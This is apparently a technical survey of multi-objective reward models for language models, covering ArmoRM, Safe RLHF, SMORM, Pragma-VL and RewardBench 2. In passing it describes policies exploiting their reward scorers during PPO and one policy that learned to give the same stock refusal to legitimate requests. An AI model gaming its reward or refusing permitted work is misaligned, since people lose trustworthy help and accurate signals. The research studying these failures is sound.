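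The gate takes only the prompt as input, so it applies the same weights to every response to that prompt. If it also took the response as input, it might give more weight to safety for a cautious answer and to helpfulness for a detailed one, favouring each answer's strengths.

Suppose that only helpfulness and safety matter. Response A scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety, and response B scores 0.4 and 0.9.

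| Prompt | Weights for helpfulness and safety | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with equal weights | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.65 | B |
| Mathematics question, with a gate | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.45 | A |
| Hazardous request, with a gate | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.80 | B |

With equal weights, B always scores higher, even on the mathematics question, where a low safety score is probably meaningless because the safety head was trained on examples of harmful content. Giving helpfulness a fixed weight above about 58% makes A score higher on that question, but also on the hazardous request. The gate can favour A in one case and B in the other if it classifies the prompts correctly. If someone disguises a hazardous request as chemistry homework and the gate assigns weights of 0.9 to helpfulness and 0.1 to safety, A scores 0.38 higher than B.

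### Removing the effect of verbosity

Most of ArmoRM's attribute scores rise with the verbosity score. The gate can't cancel this by giving verbosity a negative weight, because its weights are never negative. Before applying the gate, Wang and colleagues therefore adjust each attribute score:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbose

They choose λᵢ so that the adjusted score has zero correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. With the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the right value is

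λᵢ = Cov(rᵢ, r_verbose) / Var(r_verbose)

which is the slope of a line predicting the attribute from verbosity. ArmoRM uses the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, so finding λᵢ takes a numerical search instead.

For example, suppose helpfulness has a standard deviation of 0.20, verbosity has a standard deviation of 0.15, and their Pearson correlation is 0.6. Their covariance is then 0.018 and the variance of verbosity is 0.0225, so λ = 0.018 / 0.0225 = 0.8. A long response that scores 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.70 for verbosity has an adjusted helpfulness score of 0.80 − 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.24. A shorter response that scores 0.70 and 0.40 has an adjusted score of 0.38, so it now ranks above the long one.

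The correction treats all of the shared variation as bias, but some of it may be real, since a fuller answer can be more helpful. The correction also removes the correlation only over UltraFeedback as a whole. The correlation can remain positive on one kind of prompt and become negative on another, so when a user asks for a long essay, the correction may penalize a suitably long response.

### Training the gate

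The overall score is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores:

R = Σᵢ gᵢ(prompt) · r′ᵢ

The last stage of training uses about a million preference pairs from ten datasets, with the loss

L = −log σ(β · (R_chosen − R_rejected))

Training changes only the gate and the scale β, while the backbone and the 19 heads stay fixed. The attribute scores mostly lie between 0 and 1, so without β, a gap of 1 between two responses would give the higher-scoring one only a 73% predicted chance of being preferred, however obvious the choice. β starts at 100, where a gap of 0.02 gives 88%. Changing β changes this probability but not which response scores higher.

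This stage ran on a single graphics processor for 10,000 steps of 1,024 pairs each, or about ten passes through the data. Developers usually make far fewer passes when training a whole reward model. The finished model did better on RewardBench than the scorer it was built on.

Nobody labelled the correct weights for any prompt, so the gate learned whichever weights best predicted the recorded choices. These may differ from the annotators' priorities. A large weight on honesty means that the honesty score helped predict choices on similar prompts, but annotators may not have cared about honesty itself, because the score may also reflect something else they liked.

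### Larger heads on a frozen backbone

ArmoRM's heads are linear and use only the last token's hidden state. *IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each attribute its own small Transformer, the same type of network as the backbone. Its reward model scores questions that a peer reviewer might ask about a scientific paper. It checks whether each question takes real thought to answer (effort), draws on specific content in the paper (evidence), and concerns what the paper actually does (grounding). Each head outputs yes or no, and the overall score is the number of yeses, from 0 to 3.

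The backbone, gpt-oss-20b, is again frozen. The system pools the hidden states of the last 50 output tokens into one list of 2,880 numbers. Each head splits this list into segments, processes them with its own Transformer layers, and combines the results into a verdict. Experts annotated 572 question-paper pairs for the project, and training on these labels took under 30 minutes on one GPU.

With the same frozen backbone and pooling, the Transformer heads averaged 72% accuracy over the three attributes, compared with 65% for a standard small network. Training the backbone as well raised their average only to 73%, so in this case the choice of head mattered more than changing the backbone's features.

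However, always answering "no" might have scored higher than 72%. In the paper's human ratings of questions from reviewers and three language models, an average of 29% of questions met the effort standard, 18% met the evidence standard and 29% met the grounding standard. If the test set had a similar mix, always answering "no" would have been right about 75% of the time. The comparison between heads also uses a small test set, so a difference of 7 points doesn't establish that larger heads would help a general reward model such as ArmoRM.

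### Fixed weights, thresholds and limits

A weighted sum with the same weights for every prompt is the simplest scalarisation rule. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, trained on HelpSteer2's attribute ratings, combines its scores in this way. A developer can choose the weights by hand or fit them to preference pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

P(A preferred to B) = σ( Σᵢ wᵢ · (aᵢ − bᵢ) )

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two responses' scores on attribute i. Fitting the weights is then a logistic regression on the score differences. With five attributes there are only five numbers to learn, so it needs far less data than a gate. These weights can also be negative, which lets the rule penalise verbosity directly.

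Llama 2 used a threshold instead. During reinforcement learning, the reward was the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw out unsafe responses, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it was the helpfulness score. Of responses A and B above, A gets the higher reward on an untagged prompt, because neither safety score is below the threshold, and B gets the higher reward on a tagged one. If A's safety score fell from 0.20 to 0.14, its reward on the untagged prompt would drop from 0.9 to 0.14, and B's would be higher. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses, so the method relied heavily on the prompt tags.

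Safe RLHF sets a limit on cost and lets training find the weight. Dai and colleagues maximise the average helpfulness reward on the condition that the average cost plus a safety margin d stays at or below zero. They do this by training the policy on

E[r] − λ · (E[c] + d)

where E means the average over the policy's responses. While the policy exceeds the limit, λ rises and harm becomes more expensive. When the policy is comfortably inside it, λ falls. Take one response with a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and another with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. At λ = 0.5 the first is worth 2 and the second 1.5, but at λ = 1 they are worth 1 and 2, so the safer response wins. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, Dai and colleagues report that this balanced the two goals better than a fixed weight did.

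A limit on the average still allows individual harmful responses. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 average zero. Dai and colleagues originally applied the condition to every response, but replaced it with an average because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce the stricter version. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also objects that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet even the average limit. The paper's method requires the limit to hold with high probability.

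*A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) lists two other rules. A lexicographic rule ranks responses by the most important attribute and uses the next one only to break ties. Continuous scores almost never tie exactly, so the second attribute hardly matters unless the developer rounds the first. A multiplicative rule raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, which heavily penalises a single bad score. With weights of 0.5 each, a response scoring 0.95 and 0.05 beats one scoring 0.45 on both attributes under a weighted sum (0.50 to 0.45), but loses under the multiplicative rule (0.22 to 0.45).

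Rubric scores also need a rule for combining them. Many systems take a plain average of the criteria, which assumes they all matter equally. Others reject any response that fails a safety criterion, or reward a response only if it passes every criterion. The last rule can leave the policy with little to learn from. If a response has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent criteria, it passes all ten only 35% of the time, and a near miss earns the same as a complete failure. The judge can also read the whole rubric and give one overall score. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* reports that this worked better than scoring the criteria separately in an experiment by Gunjal and colleagues. However, it doesn't provide the individual scores that would explain the result.

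### Scores on different scales

Weights mean little unless the scores vary by similar amounts. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared ArmoRM with a Skywork scorer of the same size on about 695 pairs from RewardBench. The average gap between chosen and rejected responses ranged from 4.5 to 9.4 points for Skywork, depending on the category, and from 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM, using a plain average of ArmoRM's 19 attributes without the gate. If the two models' scores were added with equal weights, Skywork's score would in effect determine every result.

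The usual solution is to standardise each score by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation over a set of reference responses. Meta did something similar with Llama 2's combined reward and found it important for stabilising training and balancing the reward against the KL penalty.

Standardising makes the result depend on the reference set. If nearly all the reference responses are safe, the safety scores hardly vary, and dividing by their small standard deviation turns trivial differences into large ones. The same weights then emphasise safety much more than they would with a more varied set. Rescaling ratings to 0–1, as ArmoRM does, avoids this but doesn't equalise the spread. If annotators give nearly every response a 3 or a 4 for coherence, that score will have less influence than its weight suggests.

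### Attributes that overlap

Attributes with different names can measure much the same thing. ArmoRM has two scores for helpfulness, two for instruction-following and four for overall quality. If three of four equally weighted scores track helpfulness, helpfulness has 75% of the influence, even though each score's weight is only 25%.

A learned gate can correct the total, but its individual weights become hard to interpret. Suppose the two helpfulness scores always agree. Weights of 0.6 and 0 then give the same overall score as weights of 0.3 and 0.3, and the training data provides no reason to prefer either split. A developer who reads the weights might conclude that helpfulness as GPT-4 judges it doesn't matter to the overall score, when the split arose by chance in training.

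Nadaf measured how much the directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity overlap in the model's features. The similarity between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. ArmoRM's similarities ranged from 0.34 to 0.95, so some of these qualities were nearly indistinguishable by this measure. Similarities in the single-score Skywork model ranged from 0.53 to 0.92, which suggests that ArmoRM separates some qualities better, but far from completely.

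To reduce double counting, Sun and colleagues add a penalty to their loss when the network picks several criteria with similar wording. The penalty won't catch differently worded criteria that always result in the same verdict. A simple way to find those is to score a few thousand responses and look at the correlations between attributes.

### Trade-offs that a weighted sum can't reach

Suppose a user asks a borderline question and there are three possible responses. A detailed answer scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on safety, a refusal scores 0.1 and 0.9, and a careful partial answer scores 0.45 on both. None beats another on both attributes, so all three lie on the Pareto front, the set of options for which no alternative is better on one attribute without being worse on another.

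A weighted sum will never choose the partial answer, which scores 0.45 whatever the weights. If helpfulness has at least half the weight, the detailed answer scores 0.5 or more, and otherwise the refusal does. On a graph of the two attributes, the partial answer lies below the straight line joining the other two, in a dent in the front. A front with such a dent is called non-convex, and no choice of weights can select the options inside the dent. A developer can get the partial answer by requiring a safety score of at least 0.4 and then maximising helpfulness, or by multiplying the scores.

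For a policy, the problem depends on whether average scores are what matter. A policy that gives the detailed answer half the time and refuses the other half averages 0.5 on both attributes. It scores better on average than always giving the partial answer, but each user receives only one of the two extremes. Safe RLHF's limit also applies to an average, so it doesn't rule out such a policy.

In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) show a related failure in a simple simulation of a fisherman who spends his time catching fish or gathering wood. They trained policies with standard reinforcement learning on nine weighted sums, from 10% wood and 90% fish to the reverse. One of the two goals often dominated, and the results didn't follow the weights. This can happen even without a dent in the front. If catching one more fish always means gathering one less piece of wood, the front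 is a straight line, and any weighting other than an even split makes it best to pursue only one goal.

### Weights set by the user

Separate attribute scores let people choose their own trade-offs. Applying the user's weights during best-of-n sampling takes the least compute, because it needs no retraining. But it can only select from responses that the policy already produces. If all 16 sampled responses are long, a user who gives conciseness a high weight gets the shortest one, which is still long.

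Changing what the policy writes is harder. Training a separate policy for each of 11 weightings takes 11 runs. Rewarded Soups trains one policy per attribute and averages their parameters in proportion to the user's weights, so two attributes need two runs. He et al. train a single policy that takes the weights as numbers at the start of the prompt. They train it on 11 weightings of two attributes, from all of one to all of the other, to increase the weighted sum of rewards. They also penalize the policy if its average rewards differ too much from the weights. This treats a weight of 0.7 as a target reward of 0.7, which makes sense only if the rewards are on a comparable scale.

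In tests that traded humour or harmlessness against helpfulness, raising an attribute's weight in the new policy always raised its relative share of the reward. This was also true of separately trained policies and nearly true of Rewarded Soups. The new policy's main advantage was that it covered a wider and better range of trade-offs, averaging 12.2 on a standard measure of this, compared with 8.0 for the best alternative. All of these measurements came from reward models, and He and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would be stronger evidence.

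*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the policy generates text, without changing the policy's parameters. A developer can then adjust the trade-off without retraining.

Weights can't express a preference for a moderate amount of an attribute. If someone wants an explanation with a complexity of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, a positive weight on complexity favours 4 and a negative one favours 0. *Steerable Pluralism* instead describes each user by a target score for every attribute, reusing HelpSteer2's ratings to create varied targets. A language model estimates each response's attribute scores from a few examples, and the system picks the response whose scores are closest to the user's targets.

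## Whether attribute scores make a better scorer

Developers add attribute scores hoping that a reward model will rank responses more accurately, be harder for a policy to exploit, and show why it scored one response above another. Each of these benefits needs its own evidence. In many comparisons, the model with attribute heads was also trained on different data, so a better result isn't necessarily due to the attributes.

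### ArmoRM against the scorer it started from

Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM on an existing Bradley-Terry scorer, so its RewardBench results have a natural baseline:

| Category | Bradley-Terry scorer | ArmoRM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 | −2.5 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 76.8 | +11.7 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 | +4.4 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 | +10.9 |
| Prior Sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 74.3 | −0.6 |
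| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 | +5.4 |

Chat Hard and Reasoning, where one response in each pair is verifiably better, account for 5.0 of the 5.4 points. On Prior Sets, which contains the older human-preference collections, ArmoRM did slightly worse than its starting point, even though the gate's training data included 157,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpful-harmless collection, one of the sources of Prior Sets.

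The extra training data could explain much of the Reasoning gain. Reasoning tests mathematics and code, and the million pairs used to train the gate include 80,000 from a project on checking mathematical solutions step by step and 50,000 on code. A pairwise-input model with the same Llama 3 8B base scored 94.7 on Reasoning without any attribute heads. But it scored only 65.8 on Chat Hard, so the gain on Chat Hard needs another explanation.

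Wang and colleagues credit ArmoRM's design. But the backbone stayed frozen, so ArmoRM can't have learned any new features. For a given prompt, and leaving out constants, its overall score is

R = Σᵢ gᵢ · (wᵢ − λᵢ · w_verbose) · h = u · h

where h is the hidden state at the end of the response, wᵢ holds the weights of head i, gᵢ is the gate's weight for that head, and λᵢ is the verbosity correction. This is an ordinary linear head, except that its weights u change from prompt to prompt.

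Two experiments that need little compute would help explain the 5.4-point gain, but Wang and colleagues report neither. Fitting one new linear head to the same million pairs, on the same frozen features, would measure the effect of the data. Training a gate to mix 19 directions learned without attribute ratings would then measure the effect of letting the weights vary with the prompt. Any remaining gain would come from the ratings and the attributes they describe.

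Two other reward models in the comparison, with 340 billion and 70 billion parameters, were trained on HelpSteer2's attribute ratings. They scored 67.4 and 66.5 on Prior Sets, at least 7 points below the Bradley-Terry scorer, which has only 8 billion parameters. Attribute ratings may be a poor substitute for preference labels for predicting choices. The smaller scorer's training data may also have been closer to the test collections.

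### Training preference and attribute heads together

ArmoRM's ratings couldn't improve its backbone. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, propose a design called SMORM in which they can. Zhang and colleagues presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. SMORM has one head for overall preference and a set of heads for attributes, and it trains them and the backbone on the sum of two losses:

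L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + Σᵢ (wᵢ · h − ratingᵢ)²

The first term uses preference pairs and the second uses rated responses, which can come from a different dataset. After training, a developer can use the preference score, the average of the attribute scores, or the average of the two.

The table gives average accuracy over RewardBench's four main categories. "Alone" means that the model trained on only one of the two datasets.

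| Backbone and data | Preference head alone | Preference head, joint | Attribute heads alone | Attribute heads, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 pairs, UltraFeedback ratings | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs, HelpSteer2 ratings | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 pairs, UltraFeedback ratings | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 pairs, HelpSteer2 ratings | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

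The largest gain is in the last row, where the attribute heads' score rose from 66.0 to 79.9. But joint training also added 40,000 preference pairs that the attribute-only version was not trained on. Nearly all of the gain came from Chat (71.8 to 94.4) and Safety (54.3 to 83.6), while Chat Hard and Reasoning rose by 1.7 points each. ArmoRM's gains had the opposite pattern, so the two results probably have different causes.

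The preference head gained between 3.5 and 9.3 points, again with extra data, in this case rated responses. In every row, the best of four versions of a rival method called GRM came within 0.3 to 1.5 points of it. GRM uses no attribute ratings but adds a second training objective based on generating text, which suggests that much of the benefit could come from giving the backbone any useful second task. Zhang and colleagues took the baseline figures from the GRM paper instead of retraining those models. This makes differences of a point or so hard to interpret, because Malik and colleagues found gaps that large between runs with identical settings.

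### Tests that add labels but no new responses

An appendix to the SMORM paper reports better-controlled tests on a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. In one, the preference head trained on Skywork's 80K set, and the attribute heads used HelpSteer2 ratings only for responses already in that set, so joint training added labels but no new text. The preference head's average rose from 65.8 to 69.6.

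In two other tests, Zhang and colleagues turned attribute ratings into preference pairs by combining each response's scores, so the pairs added no new information. Adding the preference loss still raised the attribute heads' average from 51.3 to 56.8 with HelpSteer2 and from 50.0 to 56.3 with UltraFeedback. The improvement here must therefore come from the extra loss.

However, these baselines were very weak. Random guessing scores 50%, and another scorer from the Llama 3.2 3B family, in the paper's list of public models, scores 90.9%. Joint training may have helped a poorly trained model learn faster without raising the accuracy a well-trained one can reach.

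The paper's abstract emphasises that a 7-billion-parameter SMORM beats a 70-billion-parameter model, by 89.0 to 88.8. The smaller model needed a gate like ArmoRM's to reach that score. With a plain average of its attribute scores, the same design and data gave 79.9. The gate was trained on the same 40,000 pairs as the preference head, which scored only 77.8. The gate raised the Chat Hard score from 61.8 to 80.5.

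This jump is the strongest sign in the paper that attribute scores can add accuracy if something chooses their weights well. Zhang and colleagues don't break the jump down further, so their paper, like ArmoRM's, lacks a control that uses a gate over unnamed directions. An 8-billion-parameter version scored 90.4, level with the paper's figure for ArmoRM, after training on about a sixteenth as much data. NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter reward model averages 92.0 on the same four categories.

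Zhang and colleagues also compare nine public reward models on RM-Bench and conclude that multi-objective models do relatively badly on its easier pairs. However, they count only two of the nine as multi-objective. They class URM as single-objective, although it predicts a score for each attribute, and its average of 70.0% is almost the highest of the nine. The nine averages range from 67.4% to 70.1%, with no clear gap between the two designs.

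### Whether joint training makes a scorer harder to exploit

SMORM's main purpose is to stop a policy from earning high scores with bad responses. Zhang and colleagues argue that a policy can't easily raise several attribute scores at once without improving. In their harder test, they trained scorers on Skywork's 80K set and applied them to prompts from another collection, Unified-Feedback. SMORM again used ratings only for responses already in the Skywork set. The scorers and the policy started from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

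A gold reward model, meaning a second scorer that stands in for true human preference, judged the results. It was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on all of Unified-Feedback. For best-of-n sampling, the team varied n from 1 to 405 on 1,000 test prompts. At n = 405, the selected responses have a KL divergence from the policy's normal output of

KL = ln 405 − 404/405 ≈ 5.0

The team also trained the policy with PPO on 20,000 prompts. If the gold score falls while the score from the scorer under test rises, that indicates the policy or the selection is exploiting that scorer.

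| Scorer | Gold score during PPO | Gold score as n rises |
|---|---|---|
| GRM | Rose | Fell |
| ODIN, with separate quality and length heads | Fell | Rose modestly |
| Separate preference and attribute models, combined | Rose | Rose, but stayed below an ordinary scorer's |
| SMORM | Rose most | Rose most |

Combining two separately trained models did badly in best-of-n sampling because the weak attribute model made the combined score worse. SMORM's preference head worked about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute scores. The attribute ratings seem to have helped by improving the backbone during training, and the policy gained little from using the attribute scores afterward.

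This is good evidence for small scorers, but only under conditions that made exploitation easy. Zhang and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero during PPO, so the policy was not penalized for drifting from its starting model. When they repeated the test with 7-billion-parameter Mistral scorers, neither the ordinary scorer nor GRM showed clear signs of exploitation, although SMORM still achieved the highest gold scores. In an easier test, where the scorers trained on 20,000 examples from Unified-Feedback itself, the ordinary scorer's gold score rose during PPO and then fell, while SMORM's kept rising. But in that test SMORM also trained on HelpSteer2 responses, which the other scorers did not.

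GPT-4o compared the final policies on 500 prompts. It preferred the policy trained with SMORM to the one trained with an ordinary scorer 75.7% of the time in one data setting and 71.3% in the other. It preferred the SMORM policy to the one trained with GRM 69.5% and 65.7% of the time. GPT-4o had instructions to consider the level of detail, and SMORM's own attribute heads gave its policy higher scores for verbosity and complexity as well as for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues don't correct the win rates for length, so longer answers may account for some of the advantage.

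### What SMORM's theorems prove

Zhang and colleagues offer mathematical reasons to expect these gains. Their first theorem relates a response's preference score, r_s, to its average attribute score, r_m:

r_m ≥ c · r_s − ε

The constant c is larger when attribute ratings tend to rise with the preference score, and ε accounts for the part of the attribute scores that varies independently of it. A high preference score therefore guarantees a minimum average attribute score.

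The lower bound doesn't guarantee that the response with the higher preference score also has the higher attribute average. With c = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, a response with a preference score of 2 must average at least 0.6 on its attributes, and one with a score of 1 must average at least 0.1. Their actual averages could be 0.6 and 0.9, in which case the response with the lower preference score has the higher attribute average.

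The minimum may also be too low to be useful. In the proof, ε becomes very large if the backbone's features hardly vary in some direction, which is likely when a hidden state has thousands of dimensions. The proof also treats the features as fixed. It would apply equally to two heads fitted separately on a frozen backbone, so it can't explain what training them together adds.

A lemma in the paper connects errors in individual scores to errors in predicted preferences. Let e_A and e_B be the errors in the scores of two responses. The slope of the logistic function is never more than 1/4, so the predicted probability is wrong by at most |e_A − e_B| / 4. If MSE is the mean squared error of the scores, then

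E[(e_A − e_B)²] = 2 · MSE − 2 · E[e_A · e_B]

The lemma leaves out the last term and uses √(2 · MSE) / 4 as its limit. This is valid only if the two errors aren't negatively correlated, but they can easily be, for instance when a scorer overrates long responses and underrates short ones. Suppose the errors are +1 and −1 and the true score gap is −1. The predicted gap is then +1, which gives a preference of 73% where the true figure is 27%. The error of 0.46 exceeds the lemma's limit of 0.35. Replacing that limit with √MSE / 2 fixes the problem, since √MSE / 2 is valid whatever the correlation and still shrinks as the scores improve.

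By the second theorem, joint training gives both heads a lower error than separate training, with enough data. More labels provide more information about the backbone's parameters, so their estimates vary less. The theorem assumes that a single set of parameters is right for both kinds of label. If GPT-4's ratings of honesty and people's choices between responses call for different features, a shared backbone can't be the best fit for both, and the extra ratings can make the preference score worse. In the paper's tests, the preference head did slightly worse than an ordinary scorer when the attribute loss had ten times its usual weight.

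The argument would also apply to any second task related closely enough to the first, not just attribute scoring, and GRM's similar results are consistent with this.

### Parallel, sequential and single heads in Pragma-VL

*Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models with different heads trained on the same data. The models score responses to prompts that contain an image and text. GPT-4o rated each response from −2 to 2 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. It also chose how to weight the two ratings for each request, from all helpfulness for a harmless question to all harmlessness for a dangerous one. The weighted sum was the overall score that the models were trained to predict.

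The team trained three designs with the same 7-billion-parameter backbone and measured how often each ranked two responses correctly by overall score.

| Design | How it produces the overall score | Pairs at least 2 points apart | Pairs at least 4 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One head learns the overall score alone | 79.1% | 81.4% |
| Sequential | Two attribute heads train first; a small network then combines their scores | 85.5% | 86.8% |
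| Parallel | Attribute heads and an overall head train together | 96.3% | 98.7% |

The sequential design's final network receives only the two attribute scores, so it can't give more weight to helpfulness on a harmless question and to harmlessness on a dangerous one. Other sequential designs can avoid this limitation. ArmoRM, for example, also trains its attribute heads first, but its gate takes the prompt as input.

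The 17-point gap between the parallel and single designs comes closer to measuring the value of attribute labels, since both models saw the same responses. But the task favoured the parallel design because the correct overall score was defined as a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness, so learning those two attributes was bound to help. People's choices, by contrast, may depend on qualities that nobody rated. GPT-4o also supplied every label, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with GPT-4o.

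The three models then served as rewards for reinforcement learning. On BeaverTails-V, a benchmark of risky image-and-text prompts, GPT-4o compared each trained policy with the original one:

| Reward | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 13.9% | 29.1% |
| Sequential | 51.4% | 52.6% |
| Parallel, full procedure | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Parallel, without extra preparation of the policy | 58.5% | 65.1% |

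The policy trained against the single head learned to give the same stock refusal to harmful and legitimate requests. Single-score reward models don't usually fail so badly, and InstructGPT's policies improved when trained with one. The failure therefore looks like a problem with this particular scorer, which misranked 19% of pairs even when the two responses' labels differed by at least 4 points.

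The comparison of policies may also be uneven. In Wen and colleagues' comparison of the three designs, the figures for the parallel design match those of their full procedure to the second decimal. In that procedure, the policy first learns to recognise risks in images and imitates carefully chosen answers. Wen and colleagues don't say whether the other two policies had the same preparation. In a separate experiment without this preparation (the last row of the table), the parallel design still leads the sequential one by 7 points on helpfulness and 12 on harmlessness, so better preparation can't fully explain its lead.

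### Whether a head measures what its name claims

Wang and colleagues illustrate the appeal of attribute scores with a response that gets 40% of its score from helpfulness and 60% from its length. A developer who saw this breakdown could detect the bias toward length and remove it. The breakdown is informative only if the helpfulness head measures helpfulness and the verbosity head measures length.

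A head can predict an attribute's ratings well without measuring the attribute itself. Suppose each honesty rating is the sum of two independent parts, a general impression of quality with a variance of 0.9 and a judgement specific to honesty with a variance of 0.1. A head that captured only the general impression would have a correlation of √0.9, or about 0.95, with honesty ratings on held-out data. Yet it would give the same score to an honest response and a dishonest one that made an equally good impression. ArmoRM faces this risk, since most of its attribute scores rise with verbosity. Wang and colleagues report its overall accuracy but don't test the heads individually.

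A stricter test changes one quality and checks which scores respond. RM-Bench allows something close to this because its pairs vary style separately from content. In its "easy" pairs the better response is detailed and the worse one concise, in its "hard" pairs the styles are the other way round, and in its "normal" pairs the styles match but key information differs. Zhang and colleagues give the average difference between the better and the worse response for each HelpSteer2 attribute. Three of the five are especially revealing:

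| Training and type of pair | Correctness | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute ratings only: easy | −0.32 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Attribute ratings only: normal | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Attribute ratings only: hard | 0.32 | −0.56 | 0.05 |
| Joint training: easy | 0.43 | 0.26 | −0.30 |
| Joint training: normal | 0.43 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Joint training: hard | 0.44 | −0.30 | 0.33 |

With attribute ratings alone, the correctness head tended to score the concise response higher, whether or not it was the better one. When the styles matched, it scored neither response higher on average, so on these pairs it was closer to a measure of brevity than of correctness. The complexity head clearly distinguished detailed responses from concise ones, while the verbosity head barely did. The model was weak overall, so a stronger one might do better.

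After joint training, the correctness head scored the better response higher by almost the same amount in every style. This is an improvement, but it came from preference labels rather than new correctness ratings. The helpfulness and coherence heads also scored the better response higher in all three types of pair. All three heads may therefore have moved towards general preference, in which case a developer could still learn little from their names about how they differ.

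By the paper's definition of these differences, the verbosity head now gave concise responses the higher verbosity score. Either the head had learned the reverse of its label or the table already counts brevity as positive, and the paper doesn't make clear which. A developer who subtracted this score to discourage long answers could end up rewarding them.

Zhang and colleagues also used SMORM's attribute heads to diagnose what went wrong with the ordinary scorer during PPO. Scores for complexity and verbosity rose, while those for helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell, which matched the gold model's low scores for the responses. When the policy was trained against SMORM's preference head, all five attribute scores rose. This second result is weaker evidence of quality, because the preference and attribute heads read the same features. A policy that exploits a flaw in those features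 could raise every score together.

Nadaf looked inside ArmoRM for signs that it handles different qualities separately. For each of four groups of RewardBench pairs (helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity), he listed the ten network components that contributed most to the score. Between any two groups, the lists overlapped by 43% to 67% in ArmoRM and by 82% to 100% in the single-score Skywork model. ArmoRM's processing seems to depend more on the kind of pair than Skywork's does.

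However, the main experiments again average ArmoRM's heads, so they can't show whether any particular head measures the attribute it is named after. In a related test, Nadaf derived a direction in the network's features for each of six concepts by contrasting pairs of texts. The direction of ArmoRM's averaged reward was no closer to the one for helpfulness than to the one for hedging, with a similarity of 0.080 to each.

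Nadaf's other main finding is that a component's contribution to a score may not show how much the score depends on it. He ranked components by their contribution, and again by how much the score changed when he replaced each component's output with its output for the other response. The two rankings had an average correlation of −0.03 in ArmoRM and −0.26 in Skywork. Each average covers only three pairs, but the mismatch is possible in any network where other components can compensate for a change. A component can make up a large part of the total without being the reason that one response beats another. An attribute score with a large weight needs the same kind of test before a developer treats it as an explanation.

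### Separating the attributes from the extra labels

Joint training combined both datasets and raised the attribute heads' score from 66.0 to 79.9, probably mostly because of the added preference pairs, since a preference head trained on those pairs alone scored 68.5. ArmoRM's 5.4-point gain could come from its data, its gate, its ratings or any mix of the three. The clearest evidence that ratings help is the 3.8 points that SMORM's preference head gained on Skywork's data with no new responses, although the baseline was poor. Pragma-VL gained more, but on a task whose answers were constructed from the two rated attributes.

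In the first two of these cases, a developer could get a better single score without showing anyone the attribute scores. The possible reasons to keep the heads after training are interpretability and a gate that uses them well, but these experiments lack the controls needed to test either.

A fair comparison would train three scorers well, using the same backbone and the same human-labelled responses. The first would learn from preferences alone, the second would add a single rating for overall quality, and the third would add ratings for named attributes. If the second matched the third, the benefit would come from having more labels rather than from dividing quality into parts. HelpSteer2-Preference would suit this comparison because people both rated and compared the same responses. The comparison should test the scorers on new human choices and repeat each training run to measure the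 noise.

The comparison should also account for labelling effort, because rating two responses on five attributes takes ten times as many judgements as choosing between them. None of the experiments with SMORM, ArmoRM or Pragma-VL tests whether attribute ratings help more than using the same effort to collect additional preferences.

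## How closely scores match human preference, task by task

Some reward model benchmarks record which response a person chose and check whether the model agrees. Others include only one correct response in each set and check whether the model scores it highest, whatever people prefer. If a person prefers a friendly, neatly formatted answer with an arithmetic error to a curt but correct one, a reward model that agrees with that person passes the first kind of test and fails the second.

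Four of the tests below include Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model from Skywork AI's project to curate 40 million preference pairs. Its results range from near the top on a constructed test to no better than chance at predicting some human judgements.

### How RewardBench 2 builds its questions

In five of RewardBench 2's six domains, the scorer has to pick the one right response out of four, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are real requests to chatbots that nobody had released before, which makes it less likely that a scorer has trained on them. Malik and colleagues produced the wrong responses differently in each domain:

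| Domain | Prompts | What separates right from wrong | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The wrong responses contain factual errors, some made on instruction | Two language models, which had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Only one response obeys an added rule, such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program, then people |
| Mathematics | 183 | Only one response is correct | A majority vote among models' answers, then people |
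| Safety | 450 | One response declines a request and three comply | GPT-4o with written criteria, then people |
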